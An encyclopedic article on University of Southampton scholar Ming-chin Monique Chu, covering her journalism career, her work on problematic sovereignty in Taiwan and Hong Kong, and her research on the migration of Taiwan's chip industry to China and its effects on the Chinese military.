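# Ming-chin Monique Chu: career and research on Taiwan, China and semiconductors

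## Training, posts and fields of research

Ming-chin Monique Chu is a scholar of Chinese politics and international relations at the University of Southampton in England. Much of her published work is about semiconductors and how the spread of chip production across borders affects the security of Taiwan, China and the United States. She also studies sovereignty, particularly in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong that have some attributes of a state but not others. Her best-known work is *The East Asian Computer Chip War* (2013), a book about how Taiwan's chip industry moved to China. She and the political scientist Scott Kastner also edited a volume on globalization and security across the Taiwan Strait.

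### Chips and the Taiwan Strait

A semiconductor, or chip, is a small electronic circuit made on a wafer of material such as silicon. Almost all electronics, civilian and military, depend on chips. Many chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes advanced chips for companies such as Apple and Qualcomm. According to The China Story, a website on Chinese affairs, TSMC's lead gives Taiwan a major geopolitical advantage, while American companies dominate chip design, the related intellectual property and the equipment that factories need. China started late and has long been uncomfortable with its dependence on Taiwanese and American companies. Demand for TSMC's capacity remains intense. Chuang (2026), in *National Center for Instrumentation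 Research helps academia break 2D materials bottleneck*, described the company as running almost nonstop and reported that university researchers found it hard to collaborate with it.

Chips are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, and Peter Nolan, the Cambridge professor who wrote the foreword to Chu's book, points out that the same is true of many key parts of the industry. Modern armed forces rely heavily on long-range precision strikes, which depend on advanced chips, as the historian Chris Miller explained in a talk at the Reischauer Center, an American institute for East Asian studies. The location of a chip factory is therefore a security question even when all its customers are civilian. The skills and equipment used to make phone chips may also help a country's arms makers, and a government that buys its chips abroad has to worry about whether the supply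 will continue.

Cross-Strait relations are the political, economic and military relations between Taiwan and the People's Republic of China. Taiwan has its own elected government, armed forces and currency, but Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Taiwanese companies have nevertheless invested heavily on the mainland for decades. Chatham House warned in *Europe and Taiwan should cooperate to navigate an uncertain world* (2025) that a war could do much more damage to Europe than Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because of Taiwan's role in supplying chips and electronics.

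### From the newsroom to Southampton

Before her academic career, Chu was a reporter at the Taipei Times, an English-language daily in Taiwan. In October 2001 the Taipei Times (2001) announced that it had won a prize for its cross-Strait coverage, and it named Chu in the announcement. The judges praised the coverage for giving readers a clear picture of the roles Taiwan and China play in international forums. In June 2002 the Taipei Times (2002) reported that the National Press Council Foundation had chosen Chu as one of three journalists to receive its award, which included up to NT$500,000 for research abroad.

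A list of the scholar's publications from SOAS, the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, shows that she and the reporter are the same person. It includes a 170-page report, *American and European News Coverage and Analysis of the Sept.11 Event* (2003), which the foundation published in a collection by winners of its 12th Outstanding Journalist Award. The report also covers the war in Afghanistan and draws lessons for Taiwan.

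Chu has an MPhil and a PhD in international relations from Cambridge. Neither her University of Southampton biography nor her publisher gives the year of either degree. She very probably earned the doctorate after working as a newspaper reporter, since Chu (2008), in *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, was still presenting "preliminary findings" from her study of Taiwan's chip industry and its move to China. She could have earned the MPhil before or after her time as a reporter.

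Her next posts were at SOAS and Oxford, probably in that order, though they may have overlapped. The SOAS repository's entry for *The East Asian Computer Chip War* has a deposit date of February 2010, three years before the book came out, and links it to the school's Centre of Taiwan Studies and its politics department, which suggests she was at SOAS by then. Routledge, her publisher, describes her on its page for the book as a research fellow at St Antony's College, Oxford, and a postdoctoral research officer in Taiwan Studies at the university's School of Interdisciplinary Area Studies. Publishers usually write these descriptions at about the time of publication, which would place her Oxford posts after SOAS.

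From there she went to Southampton as Lecturer in Chinese Politics. Her biographies again omit the starting date. Her University of Southampton staff profile, *Doctor Ming-chin Monique Chu*, still listed her as Lecturer in June 2026, but the university's project page *Economic Statecraft and Semiconductor Supply Chain Vulnerability* listed her as Associate Professor in August. The higher title is most likely the current one. Neither page dates the promotion, and it may have come before that summer, since universities rarely update all their pages at once.

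She teaches Chinese politics, China's role in global politics, theories of international relations and contemporary security. SOAS and Southampton have both given her teaching awards.

### How she came to study semiconductors

Chu explains her choice of subject in a single paragraph on an Oxford website. In *Impact of globalization on security*, she writes that the effect of globalization on security has fascinated her "since my PhD days at Cambridge". By this account, she began with the general question of how the spread of production across borders affects security relations between states, then took as her case the migration of Taiwan's chip sector to China, which she calls understudied. Her thesis on the subject became the 2013 book.

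The case would naturally appeal to someone with that question because the product has military uses, the two governments involved are in a dispute that could end in war, and the United States has a stake in both the industry and the dispute. This is a reconstruction, since Chu's paragraph does not explain why she preferred chips to other industries or when in her doctoral work she settled on them. It also does not mention her years at the newspaper. She had reported on Taiwan and China before she wrote a thesis about them, and both lines of her research rely heavily on interviews, so some influence seems likely, though this is a guess.

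Chu's publications show that she took up the subject of semiconductors early and stayed with it. SOAS lists a 2008 article in English and French versions, a 2012 chapter on the chip industry and Taiwan's economic security, and, in 2013, the book and a chapter of case studies on semiconductor links across the Strait. Nolan calls the industry "little-studied" at the time and credits her with getting deep inside it in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. He wrote the book's foreword, so this is a supporter's view rather than an independent review. Her later work on chips includes a 2023 article on the Chinese military's supply and evidence to a House of Lords committee.

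### Sovereignty on China's periphery

Chu's other long-running project studies what she calls problematic sovereignty, in which a government has some parts of authority or international recognition while others are missing or in dispute. She applies the term to several places that Beijing governs or claims, which don't fit the tendency of textbooks to treat sovereignty as something a government either has or lacks. *Concepts of sovereignty and contested states*, an early outline of the project, names Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet as its three cases. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, took over Hong Kong from Britain in 1997, and rules Tibet directly.

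The theory comes from Stephen Krasner, an American scholar of international relations who argued that the word "sovereignty" covers four distinct things. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside powers from a state's internal affairs, and domestic sovereignty is a government's effective control over its own territory. The fourth kind is control over what crosses the border. A government can have one kind without the others. In *Problematic Sovereignty on China's Periphery*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, Chu keeps the first three and divides international legal sovereignty into recognition in law (de jure) and recognition in practice (de facto).

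That division is especially useful for Taiwan because few governments formally recognize it as a state, but many treat it much like one. A score based only on legal recognition would leave out most of Taiwan's foreign relations.

#### Taiwan's entry into APEC

In *No Need to Beg China?*, published in The China Quarterly, a leading journal of research on China, Chu (2016) examines how Taiwan and China came to join Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) together in 1991. APEC, a forum of economies around the Pacific, was the first intergovernmental organization Taiwan had managed to enter since it lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing in 1971. Chu reconstructs the diplomacy from interviews with members of the elite and from primary and secondary sources.

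Chu argues that Taiwan got into APEC not only because Beijing allowed it, but also because of changes inside Taiwan, in its external environment and in the course of the diplomacy itself. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, draws on her article for its history of the accession and highlights the lobbying by Taiwanese elites, the opposition from APEC members and non-members, and the use of mediators in the negotiations.

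Her finding, "rather than China alone", is modest. It leaves China with a good deal of influence, and Beijing's consent could still have been necessary. But it does mean that Taiwan's diplomats had room to act, which an account centered on Beijing would leave out. A single success in a forum for economic cooperation cannot show how much room they would have elsewhere.

The terms of membership also illustrate what Chu means by partial sovereignty. Taiwan can send its economy minister to ministerial meetings, but its president may not attend the annual summit and must send a delegate instead. The Global Taiwan Institute still considers the forum a growing opportunity for contact between governments, as pressure from Beijing closes off much of Taiwan's other diplomacy.

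#### Hong Kong after 1997

Hong Kong presents the opposite problem, because nobody disputes that it legally belongs to China and the question is how much authority Beijing has left to the local government. In the Oxford talk, Chu draws on interviews with members of the elite from 2014 to 2018 and on her own observation in the city. She begins with the negotiations that led to the Joint Declaration, the 1984 agreement in which Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China. China accepted "One Country, Two Systems", which departed from the usual rules of sovereignty in all three of Krasner's senses and gave Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy.

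Chu argues that Beijing has since been taking back part of this. She sees the change in de facto international legal sovereignty and in domestic sovereignty, where China's share has grown at Hong Kong's expense. In her account, the domestic change involved a series of repressive policies from 2003 on. Flaws in the design of Hong Kong's institutions also let its government increasingly carry out Beijing's will, and the standing committee of China's legislature could use its power to interpret the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document. Protests, a localist movement and calls for self-determination or independence worked against this shift. The national security law that Beijing enacted for Hong Kong in 2020, after this fieldwork, extended the shift she had described.

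Chu argues that Beijing changed course because its calculation of its interests changed. Hong Kong mattered less economically. She puts its output at 30 percent of China's in 1997 and 3 percent in 2015, though World Bank figures put the 1997 share closer to 18 percent, which makes the fall smaller but still very large. China had also grown more powerful and less willing to consider demands it saw as a threat to the regime, such as a genuine election of the city's leader.

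This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for how control shifted. Interviews and observation in Hong Kong are a good way to learn what happened to the city's institutions, but a less direct way to learn how leaders in Beijing reasoned. Her two causes are also hard to tell apart, because Hong Kong's economic weight fell as China's power rose, and either could have produced a harder line. Her other cases might help, since neither Taiwan nor Tibet followed Hong Kong's economic path.

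#### The planned book

Chu intends to bring the three cases together in her second monograph, *Achilles Heel of the Dragon*. The title reflects a worry she raises in the Hong Kong talk, that unrest in China's border regions could destabilize the country as a rising superpower. The whole project now draws on more than 210 interviews, many with people whom mainstream studies rarely include, according to the University of Southampton. The Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation, a Taipei-based body that supports research on Taiwan and China abroad, funded the work through two rounds of grants, alongside an award from Southampton. The foundation is also funding her current project on chip policy, which runs from 2025 to 2028.

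The book has taken longer than she first planned. In an early outline, she expected to produce a monograph and a series of articles within three years. The Budapest Forum's speaker biography, *Ming-chin Monique Chu*, describes her as completing the manuscript, and in June 2026 her staff profile still listed the book among the project's expected results.

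## The book on the move of Taiwan's chip industry to China

Chu's doctoral question was whether the spread of chip production across borders makes states less secure. She worked towards an answer first in the 2008 article *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, then in *The East Asian Computer Chip War* (2013), and finally in a chapter in the volume she edited with Scott Kastner. All three deal with what she calls sectoral migration, the movement of Taiwan's chip industry to China along with its money, people and technology.

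The question has two familiar, opposing answers. Trade may make governments safer, because they would lose more in a war, or less safe, because it strengthens a rival. Taiwan's chipmakers are a hard case for both answers because they were building up an industry in a country that claims their island and might one day attack it.

### A broader idea of security

Chu takes a widener's approach to security, counting economic and technological threats as well as military ones and looking beyond governments for their causes. The traditional view covers only threats from other states and their armed forces. Chu ended the 2008 article by urging other scholars to take the wider approach too.

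The choice between a strictly military definition of security and a wider one matters here because companies and engineers made many of the decisions about the move. When a Taiwanese manager leaves to run a chip factory in Shanghai, an analyst using the military definition has little to study until the factory's products or skills reach the Chinese armed forces. Under the wider definition, the manager's departure can already threaten Taiwan, which may lose jobs and part of its technical lead.

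A drawback of this approach is that some of what Chu calls economic insecurity is hard to tell apart from ordinary competition. Companies move abroad and competitors catch up all the time, and a scholar who treats every such loss as a security threat risks making the term "security" meaningless. The argument for treating chips as a security matter is stronger than for most products because armed forces depend on them.

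### What the interviews can show

For the book, Chu combined secondary data with over 160 rounds of elite interviews. She may have interviewed some people more than once. Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on Chinese military technology at the University of California San Diego, describes the interviewees as policymakers and industry participants in his endorsement on the publisher's page.

Interviews were probably the only way to learn much of this. A company that breaks its own government's investment rules doesn't publish the details, and official figures cover only approved investment. Executives can explain why and how they moved, and officials can describe what they feared.

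The fears that interviewees expressed are harder to use as evidence. If an official in Washington worries about Taiwanese know-how in Chinese missiles, that shows there is concern in Washington, but it is poor evidence that the missiles use the know-how. Interviewees also have their own interests. An executive may play down a violation, and an official who wants tighter rules may exaggerate a danger. Chu's secondary data can correct some of these problems. But neither the interviews nor the data can settle how China's chip industry would have developed without Taiwan, and her argument depends a good deal on that comparison.

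### Why the companies moved

Mok's (2023) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Why is Taiwan successful in holding a key position in the global value chain*, summarizes the book's explanation. Chu begins with the features of the industry that let production spread. Companies can carry out the separate stages of chipmaking in different countries, and chips are light enough to ship long distances cheaply. Design work was becoming more automated, but also more complex, which increased the need for highly skilled engineers.

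These features made it possible to move chip production. Chu writes that Taiwanese companies chose China mainly because they wanted access to its market and to its engineers and technicians. She treats lower costs, subsidies, tax incentives and better infrastructure as secondary. She also lists political motives, including fear of instability in cross-Strait economic relations and a desire to contribute to China's rise.

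Figures from the period support her emphasis on the market. China's share of world demand for chips rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 13 percent about three years later. Companies with Taiwanese investment made more than 70 percent of the electronics produced in China, so many of the buyers were Taiwanese, and the chipmakers were largely following their customers. In China Economic Review's *Lost in the fog*, a Toshiba official estimates that 70 percent of notebook computers came from the area between Shanghai, Suzhou and Hangzhou.

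Chinese tax policy also encouraged the move. According to China Economic Review, Beijing had until recently charged 17 percent value-added tax on imported chips, including those from Taiwan, but only 3 percent on chips made locally. The magazine also quotes an executive at ProMOS, a Taiwanese memory-chip maker, who thought Taiwan's universities could not produce more graduates.

Taiwan's government restricted these investments, and in the 2008 article Chu examines how businesses violated the restrictions. Money often crossed the Strait indirectly, and a company registered in a third place could hide the money's origin. People were even harder to control, because an engineer could resign and take a job in Shanghai.

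Chu opens the book's chapter on the migration by quoting a speaker who doubts that there would "be much of a semiconductor industry in China today" without Taiwan. The speaker says that money, people and management skills moved from Taiwan to China, and thinks China should be grateful. This is one person's rather proud opinion, but the early history of China's largest foundry suggests that the emphasis on skills is plausible.

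### The founding of SMIC

Richard Chang founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai in April 2000. He was born in Nanjing, grew up in Taiwan and spent two decades at Texas Instruments, where he helped to build chip factories in several countries. He then ran a foundry in Taiwan until TSMC bought it in 2000. He wanted to build a plant in mainland China, but TSMC's head, Morris Chang, did not, so Richard Chang resigned, gave up his TSMC shares and started SMIC.

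By May Chang had recruited hundreds of engineers, and construction started in August. SMIC later built three plants in Shanghai for eight-inch wafers and two in Beijing for 12-inch wafers, and bought another from Motorola in Tianjin. Chang reportedly also built 1,500 homes for employees and a bilingual school for their children, which would have mattered to engineers deciding whether to bring their families from Taiwan. The Taipei Times later reported that local authorities had helped the company with land and tax exemptions.

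SMIC fits Chu's account of the migration well and shows why Taiwan's rules had so little effect. The company was registered offshore and was never a subsidiary of a Taiwanese chipmaker, so Taipei had no parent company's investment to refuse. The government instead ordered Chang to withdraw his own investment and fined him when he refused, but by then the people and their experience were already in Shanghai.

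The transfer of technology is better documented, because TSMC sued SMIC in the United States in 2003, alleging patent infringement and theft of trade secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay US$175 million, but a California jury later found that it had broken the settlement by keeping documents and revealing TSMC's secrets in patent applications. In 2009 SMIC gave TSMC another US$200 million and a 10 percent stake. Such court findings are stronger evidence of a transfer than an executive's recollection, although they cover only one company.

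### The debate over eight-inch wafers

While SMIC was building its first plants, Taiwan was arguing over whether its own foundries should also build plants in China to process eight-inch wafers, then the industry's mainstay. Factories were only beginning to use twelve-inch wafers, which have more than twice the area and so yield many more chips each.

Opponents of lifting the ban early, writing in the Taipei Times in March 2002, relied on a forecast from Taiwan's main state-backed industrial research institute. According to the forecast, if the government lifted the ban immediately, the industry's output in 2005 would be NT$217.9 billion lower than if the ban stayed, and it would employ 18,000 fewer people. Those losses equaled almost a third of the industry's 2002 output and about a fifth of its jobs. The forecast counted every loss in Taiwan as a gain for China, so it barely accounted for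 orders that a plant in China might win but Taiwan would never have received.

Supporters of opening argued that if Taiwanese companies stayed away, others would build the plants. Opponents pointed out that Dutch, Canadian and Japanese companies had already invested in Chinese foundries without much success, and that a joint venture between Japan's NEC and China's Hua Hong still couldn't compete with Taiwan despite fairly advanced equipment. They argued that Taiwan's advantage lay in manufacturing technique, management and the cluster of companies around Hsinchu. This is some of the best support for Chu's view of the migration, because it suggests that China could buy the machines but lacked people who knew how to run them well.

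The same opponents misjudged SMIC. They compared engineers who had already left to "disbanded soldiers" and thought China could not threaten Taiwan's industry for another decade as long as TSMC and its rival UMC stayed in Taiwan. They also reported that Morris Chang expected production in China to cost more than in Taiwan within five years, and that he cited the market as the reason to go. Chu later ranked the motives in the same order.

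That spring the government compromised by allowing a small number of eight-inch plants in China, on condition that a company first had 12-inch production running in Taiwan. The opponents had suggested such a condition if the move proved inevitable. They had also warned that the worst policy would let those who left illegally gain on the companies that obeyed the law. SMIC's head start had roughly that effect.

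### Four kinds of insecurity

In 2008 Chu focused mainly on the technological and defense security of Taiwan and the United States. By 2013 she was also considering economic security and what the industry's move meant for China. The book sets out four consequences, which threaten different countries.

Economic insecurity is mainly Taiwan's problem. China Business Intelligence's *Technology Transfer from Taiwan to China* describes the government in Taipei as even more worried about a "hollowed out" economy than about the leakage of technology. It had reason to worry, since by 2003 about 60 percent of Taiwan's computer hardware was made in mainland China and only about 26 percent on the island.

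The chip industry did not follow the same course. The opponents of 2002 put Taiwan's share of world foundry production at 77 percent by value, and Mok gives 73 percent of foundry revenue for 2018. The two measures may differ slightly, but if the industry had emptied out, its share would have fallen much further. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Companies Poised for Leadership in China* (2008) predicted that looser rules would send the less profitable production to China and that Taiwanese companies would increasingly dominate a joint market. The council promotes business between the US and Taiwan and had an interest in looser rules, but its prediction was largely right. Taiwan may also have kept its lead partly because the rules kept the best plants at home.

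The second consequence is a stronger Chinese chip industry, which helps to modernize China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and shifts the balance of power towards Beijing. This threatens Taiwan and the United States and benefits China. Chu argues that the migration greatly helped a Chinese industry that had long been weak. Her argument calls for some caution, because USITC, the US government's trade commission, found that foreign companies' wafer production in China was still a very small share of the world total in 2008, despite generous incentives and the world's largest national chip market.

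That finding limits her claim but does not refute it. A small share of world output can still be a large addition to a weak industry, and armed forces need far fewer chips than phone makers do. Whether the skills reached military suppliers matters more, and Chu took up that question a decade later in *China's defence semiconductor industrial base in an age of globalisation* (2024).

Chu's third heading, technological insecurity, covers two fears. One is that China will narrow the technical gap, which worries Taiwan and the United States. The other is "chipping", the insertion of a hidden, harmful change into a chip before it reaches its user. China, like anyone else who buys chips from a potential enemy, has reason to fear this. After Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013, Chinese state media hinted that American chip companies had helped to collect data, although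 The China Story notes that there was no public evidence of this.

The fourth is the denial of critical chips to a country that depends on foreign suppliers. The worry for the United States is that its weapons may need chips from factories it doesn't control. China's position is in some ways worse, because its main suppliers are Taiwan, which it threatens, and American companies, which are subject to its chief rival's laws. ISDP (2025), a research institute in Stockholm, has pointed out that a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would cut China off from advanced chips.

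According to the "silicon shield" argument, this dependence protects Taiwan because so much of the world needs its chips. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this: interdependence does not automatically produce a military commitment, and states can find other suppliers over time. Chu's second and fourth consequences are also in tension, because the more China's own industry improves, the less China has to fear from a cut-off and the less the shield would restrain it. Taiwanese companies that helped to build that industry may therefore have weakened one of the island's protections, even if they lost no business by doing so.

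### The argument against the Pentagon

The third stage came in *Globalization and Security Relations across the Taiwan Strait* (Chu and Kastner, 2015), a volume about cross-Strait relations after President Ma Ying-jeou's election in 2008, when tension between the two governments fell sharply. It brings together chapters on subjects from Taiwan's defense to company mergers and criminal networks. The China Quarterly reviewed the book in 2017.

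In her own chapter, Chu disputes the US Department of Defense's Realist claims, which treated world politics as a contest for power between states, and calls them unexamined. Like the Pentagon, she asks how far the migration helped to modernize the PLA and shift the balance of power, but she disagrees about who became vulnerable. On the simplest Realist view, China gains whatever the others lose, but Chu finds that the migration made all the key players vulnerable in more complicated ways.

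Her answer to the original question is therefore a qualified yes, because globalization made each of the three less secure in some respects. But a list of vulnerabilities does not show which of them lost most overall, or whether China's new dependence on foreign suppliers outweighed its military gains.

### Reception and the main objection

Much of the published praise for the book, like Nolan's, comes from endorsements rather than reviews. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations praised its "depth and rigor", and Cheung called the subject important but poorly understood. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, cited the book in its 2015 annual report, according to the University of Southampton.

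Mok raises the most substantial objection. He groups Chu with scholars who explain the migration by market forces, and argues that she neglects the Taiwanese state. In his view, Taiwan's government built up the chip industry as part of a national security strategy, so a full account must explain why it then seemed to let the industry leave. Mok prefers theories in which the state adapts to globalization and uses it, for example by accepting some production in China to keep Taiwanese companies competitive.

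Chu's 2008 article, *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, begins to answer Mok's objection. Its title and its attention to broken rules suggest that the government tried to stop the migration and often failed. That description fits SMIC, but it fits the 2002 compromise less well, because the government weighed the risks and deliberately let some plants go. Mok is right that business motives cannot explain that decision. But his objection concerns the causes of the migration, and Chu's four consequences could hold whether Taipei lost control or gave some of it away.

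### Taiwan's rules since 2013

After the book came out, Taiwan at first loosened its rules further. In 2015 it began to let chipmakers build wholly owned 12-inch plants in China, and TSMC opened one, Fab 16, in Nanjing in 2018. The Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* describes a production line there as one of the most advanced in China. In a limited search of profiles on a Chinese networking site, the foundation also found what looks like significant movement of staff between TSMC's Chinese plants and Chinese companies, some of which supply firms under sanctions. Staff who move this way can take skills with them, even from an approved plant.

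Taiwan has since shifted toward tighter controls. In 2022 it made stealing key technologies for a foreign power a serious crime, and in June 2025 it placed Huawei and SMIC under export controls, so Taiwanese companies now need a license to supply them. In *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*, the chip analysis firm TechInsights expects customers to move orders to Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, but warns that the restrictions may speed up China's development of its own tools and materials.

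People remain the hardest part of the industry to control. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of illegally hiring engineers, in an inquiry into 11 Chinese companies. They had searched 34 sites and questioned 90 people since December 2024, according to Invezz's *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms, alleges SMIC poached engineers* (2025). SMIC had allegedly hidden its recruitment behind a Samoa-registered company with an office in Taiwan's main technology hub, according to Wccftech's *China's SMIC Purportedly Busted Trying To Poach Engineers From TSMC's Hometown*.

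## The article on Taiwan and the Chinese military's chip supply

Chu's article *China's defence semiconductor industrial base in an age of globalisation* examines whether engineers who leave Taiwan for Chinese chipmakers strengthen the Chinese armed forces as well as the companies they join. The military benefit is harder to establish than the benefit to the companies. The Journal of Strategic Studies, an academic journal on military affairs, published the article online in February 2023 and in print in 2024, and it is free to read.

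Chu argues that as chip production spread across borders, resources flowed from Taiwan to Chinese counterparts with links to the PLA. In her account, these resources improved the PLA's capabilities, which affected security relations between China, the United States and Taiwan. Each step of the argument depends on the one before. The public evidence is strongest for the spread of production and gets weaker as the argument moves toward actual weapons.

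### From a worry to a claim

Chu had written about the PLA before. One chapter of the book covers the history of China's defense and commercial chip industries, and how policymakers and senior executives saw their importance for national security. Earlier, in the 2008 article, Chu had listed China's institutional reforms among the factors that made the migration of Taiwan's industry more worrying.

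The article makes a stronger claim than the book. In her summary of the book, Chu writes of "security concerns over the prospect" of China's rising chip capability and what it would contribute to military modernization. In the article, she argues that the resources reached companies linked to the PLA and improved its capabilities. Showing that this has already happened requires different evidence from raising a concern about the future. A scholar has to trace money, people or technology from a Taiwanese company to a Chinese one, and from there into military equipment.

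The article is also narrower than the book, which covered Taiwan's economic losses and the supply of critical chips as well as the military effects.

### Which companies have links to the PLA?

A chip company described as "linked to the PLA" may belong to a state arms group, sell to one, hold a license for military work or share a laboratory with a military university. Only some of these ties involve putting chips into weapons. Even when a company does supply the armed forces, its military chips may involve no input from Taiwan.

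Chu's sources on the military side include handbooks on military components, Chinese engineering journals, product guides from state research institutes and notices from individual companies. In one notice, the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics announced that its "Shenwei I" had won a first-class national defense technology award. In another, from 2007, a research institute of the state arms maker Norinco reported that five types of chip had passed their final design tests.

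Announcements like these are decent evidence of military work, though companies have reasons to advertise their successes. To show a Taiwanese contribution, a researcher would also need records of investment, staff or manufacturing orders that connect the same company to Taiwan at about the same time.

SMIC, the Shanghai foundry that Richard Chang founded with engineers from Taiwan, is the most obvious candidate for a complete chain from Taiwan to the Chinese military. Taiwan's contribution to SMIC is well documented, partly through TSMC's lawsuits. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, records that the United States added SMIC to its Entity List in 2020, which means companies need a license to send it American technology. Washington cited SMIC's dealings with China's military industry, while SMIC has said that it serves only civilian and commercial customers. The listing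 is a government's judgment, perhaps based on intelligence, and does not identify a specific weapon that contains an SMIC chip.

More recent evidence suggests that people continue to move. Besides staff moving from TSMC's Chinese plants, the Jamestown Foundation found several former senior TSMC employees who had left Taiwan to work or do business in China. It also describes recruitment events that Chinese government bodies organized for ethnic Chinese students and employees abroad.

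*Taiwan in the Hidden War* (Chen and Swanström, 2026) adds other channels, including corporate espionage and Chinese investment in Taiwanese companies. In the migration Chu's book describes, money went the other way, from Taiwan to China. Chen and Swanström also report that Taiwan has prosecuted 159 people since 2020 for spying for China. That figure covers espionage in general, so it does not measure how much chip technology has leaked.

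Most of this evidence documents a commercial tie to a Chinese company, or a move to a job at one, but does not show what the company then did for the PLA.

A Taiwanese company can also operate extensively in China without being a military supplier. The Jamestown Foundation's *Contract Manufacturing and Technology Transfer Risks* examines companies that make products for other brands. The Taiwanese ones have growing links to Communist Party organizations, but the foundation found no clear evidence that they are as embedded in the defense sector as some of their Chinese competitors. It warns that Beijing presses manufacturers to direct dual-use technology to the military, and that foreign clients will find it increasingly difficult to keep their contributions separate.

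### How civilian chips reach the armed forces

The link between a civilian chipmaker and the PLA is what Chu and others call civil-military integration, the use of civilian companies and technology for military purposes. Its present form under Xi Jinping is called military-civil fusion, but the policy is older than that name. Chu cites rules that China's defense industry regulator issued in 2005 on licenses for weapons research and production, and its 2007 guide for non-state companies that wanted to enter the defense industry.

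ISDP's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the Chinese military's chip supply developed. Under Mao, chips were a small part of a Soviet-style state defense industry, in which research institutes and factories took orders from above and had little to do with each other. In the 1980s the military lost its privileged position as Beijing cut arms production, and civilian demand gradually overtook military demand. From the mid-1990s civilian companies led the industry's technical progress, and the PLA increasingly became a demanding customer of these companies.

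That last period matters most for Chu's argument. ISDP finds that military modernization came to depend on civilian advances in those years, when engineers and managers from Taiwan were helping to build China's civilian industry. If both accounts are right, Taiwanese help could have benefited the PLA indirectly, by improving the industry from which it bought.

Under Xi, according to ISDP, the state has built a more centralized system to steer civilian capabilities toward defense, relying on a "national team" of mostly civilian firms. In March 2023, a month after Chu's article appeared online, the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission as the country's highest authority on science policy, according to an earlier ISDP brief. This later tightening suggests that the military value of a transfer can change long after it takes place. An engineer who joined a commercial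 foundry in 2003 may have had nothing to do with weapons, but his colleagues would still have the skills he taught them when the state began to direct the company toward military needs.

Chen and Swanström go further, arguing that military-civil fusion means any technology transfer could be relevant to military applications. That may be a sensible assumption for an official deciding whether to approve an investment, but it's not much use to a historian of the PLA, because it doesn't distinguish technology that ended up in missiles from technology that ended up in washing machines.

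### Did Taiwan's help improve the PLA's electronics?

The PLA's small demand for chips lends some support to this step of Chu's argument. *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China's Semiconductor Industry*, a 2022 analysis from Stanford's DigiChina project that Chu cites, projects that the PLA's annual spending on chips will peak at $853 million. That is less than 0.3 percent of the more than $300 billion China spends on imported chips each year, and it would still be less than 3 percent if the projection were ten times too low. DigiChina concludes that SMIC could quickly produce enough chips to make the military self-sufficient, although Chinese foundries are far from able to supply the whole country.

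The PLA can also do a good deal with older technology. Chin (2025), in *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain*, explains that chips of 28 nanometers and above, which are several generations old, are essential in defense electronics as well as in cars and power systems. Weapons take years to develop, and their designers have to choose components well before production begins. A factory too outdated to compete in phone chips could therefore still make chips that are adequate for many weapons.

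Military uses of AI are a partial exception. The China Story notes that Beijing wants an "intelligent" military and that advanced logic chips, TSMC's specialty, are crucial to AI. For military AI, the skills China gained from Taiwan twenty years ago matter less than access to the newest chip production.

The small size of the military market supports Chu's argument, because even a modest flow of people and know-how could make a large difference to the PLA. But it also weakens the case that Taiwan was necessary, since China might have met such limited needs with its own institutes, equipment from Japan or Europe, or chips bought abroad. ISDP describes China's chip industry and its military as advancing in parallel, and attributes the industry's progress to factors including rising civilian demand and foreign technology in general. Taiwan's contribution is hard to separate from these other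 factors.

It may never be possible to measure that share precisely. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explains part of the difficulty in *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023). Technical expertise, management skill and business contacts often travel with capital and technology, and governments find them much harder to confine to an approved user. They are also much harder for a researcher to trace than a machine with a serial number and an invoice, because an engineer's advice on reducing defects, for example, usually leaves no public record.

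The age of the evidence also limits the article. Many of the Chinese sources in Chu's bibliography date from 2002 to 2007, and relatively few are from the 2010s. These sources suit a study of the first wave of migration but are less useful for understanding the PLA's suppliers today. Later researchers will probably find this gap harder to fill. According to CNA's *Intersections Issue 5*, foreign companies and research institutions lost access to a range of Chinese corporate and academic databases after China updated its counter-espionage law in 2023. One of these was Wind, a Shanghai service that investors had widely used to research Chinese companies.

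Taiwanese resources probably helped the PLA to some extent. The companies that gained most from Taiwan were among the most capable in China, and the PLA increasingly depended on the civilian industry. The size of the effect and the weapons involved are much less certain.

### Hardware Trojans

Chu also claims that the flow of resources improved the PLA's capabilities for "Trojan Horse attacks". A hardware Trojan is a hidden change to a chip, of the kind she calls "chipping" in the book. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, describes how malicious circuitry could be hidden in a chip during design or manufacture and triggered months or years later. Until then the chip may work normally, so a buyer who checks only that it works could easily miss the change. The risk grows as chips become more complicated and pass through more companies before reaching the user.

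Better chipmaking would help an attacker plant a Trojan in a chip. The attacker has to understand the chip well enough to alter it without spoiling it, and needs access to the design or the factory. A strong domestic industry makes both easier. If it also exports a lot, its chips end up inside other countries' equipment. The attacker needs this as much as technical skill, because a Trojan in a Chinese chip can't threaten an American missile that contains no Chinese chips.

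For this reason, the older chips that Chin describes may be a more realistic route than the most advanced ones. China's factories are more competitive in older chips, which go into a huge range of equipment. *Taking on the World's Factory*, a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal on this part of the market, calls built-in defects a "secondary but significant risk". It warns that control over components in infrastructure or military hardware could let China paralyze American society or government in a crisis, but treats a cut-off of chip supplies as the greater danger.

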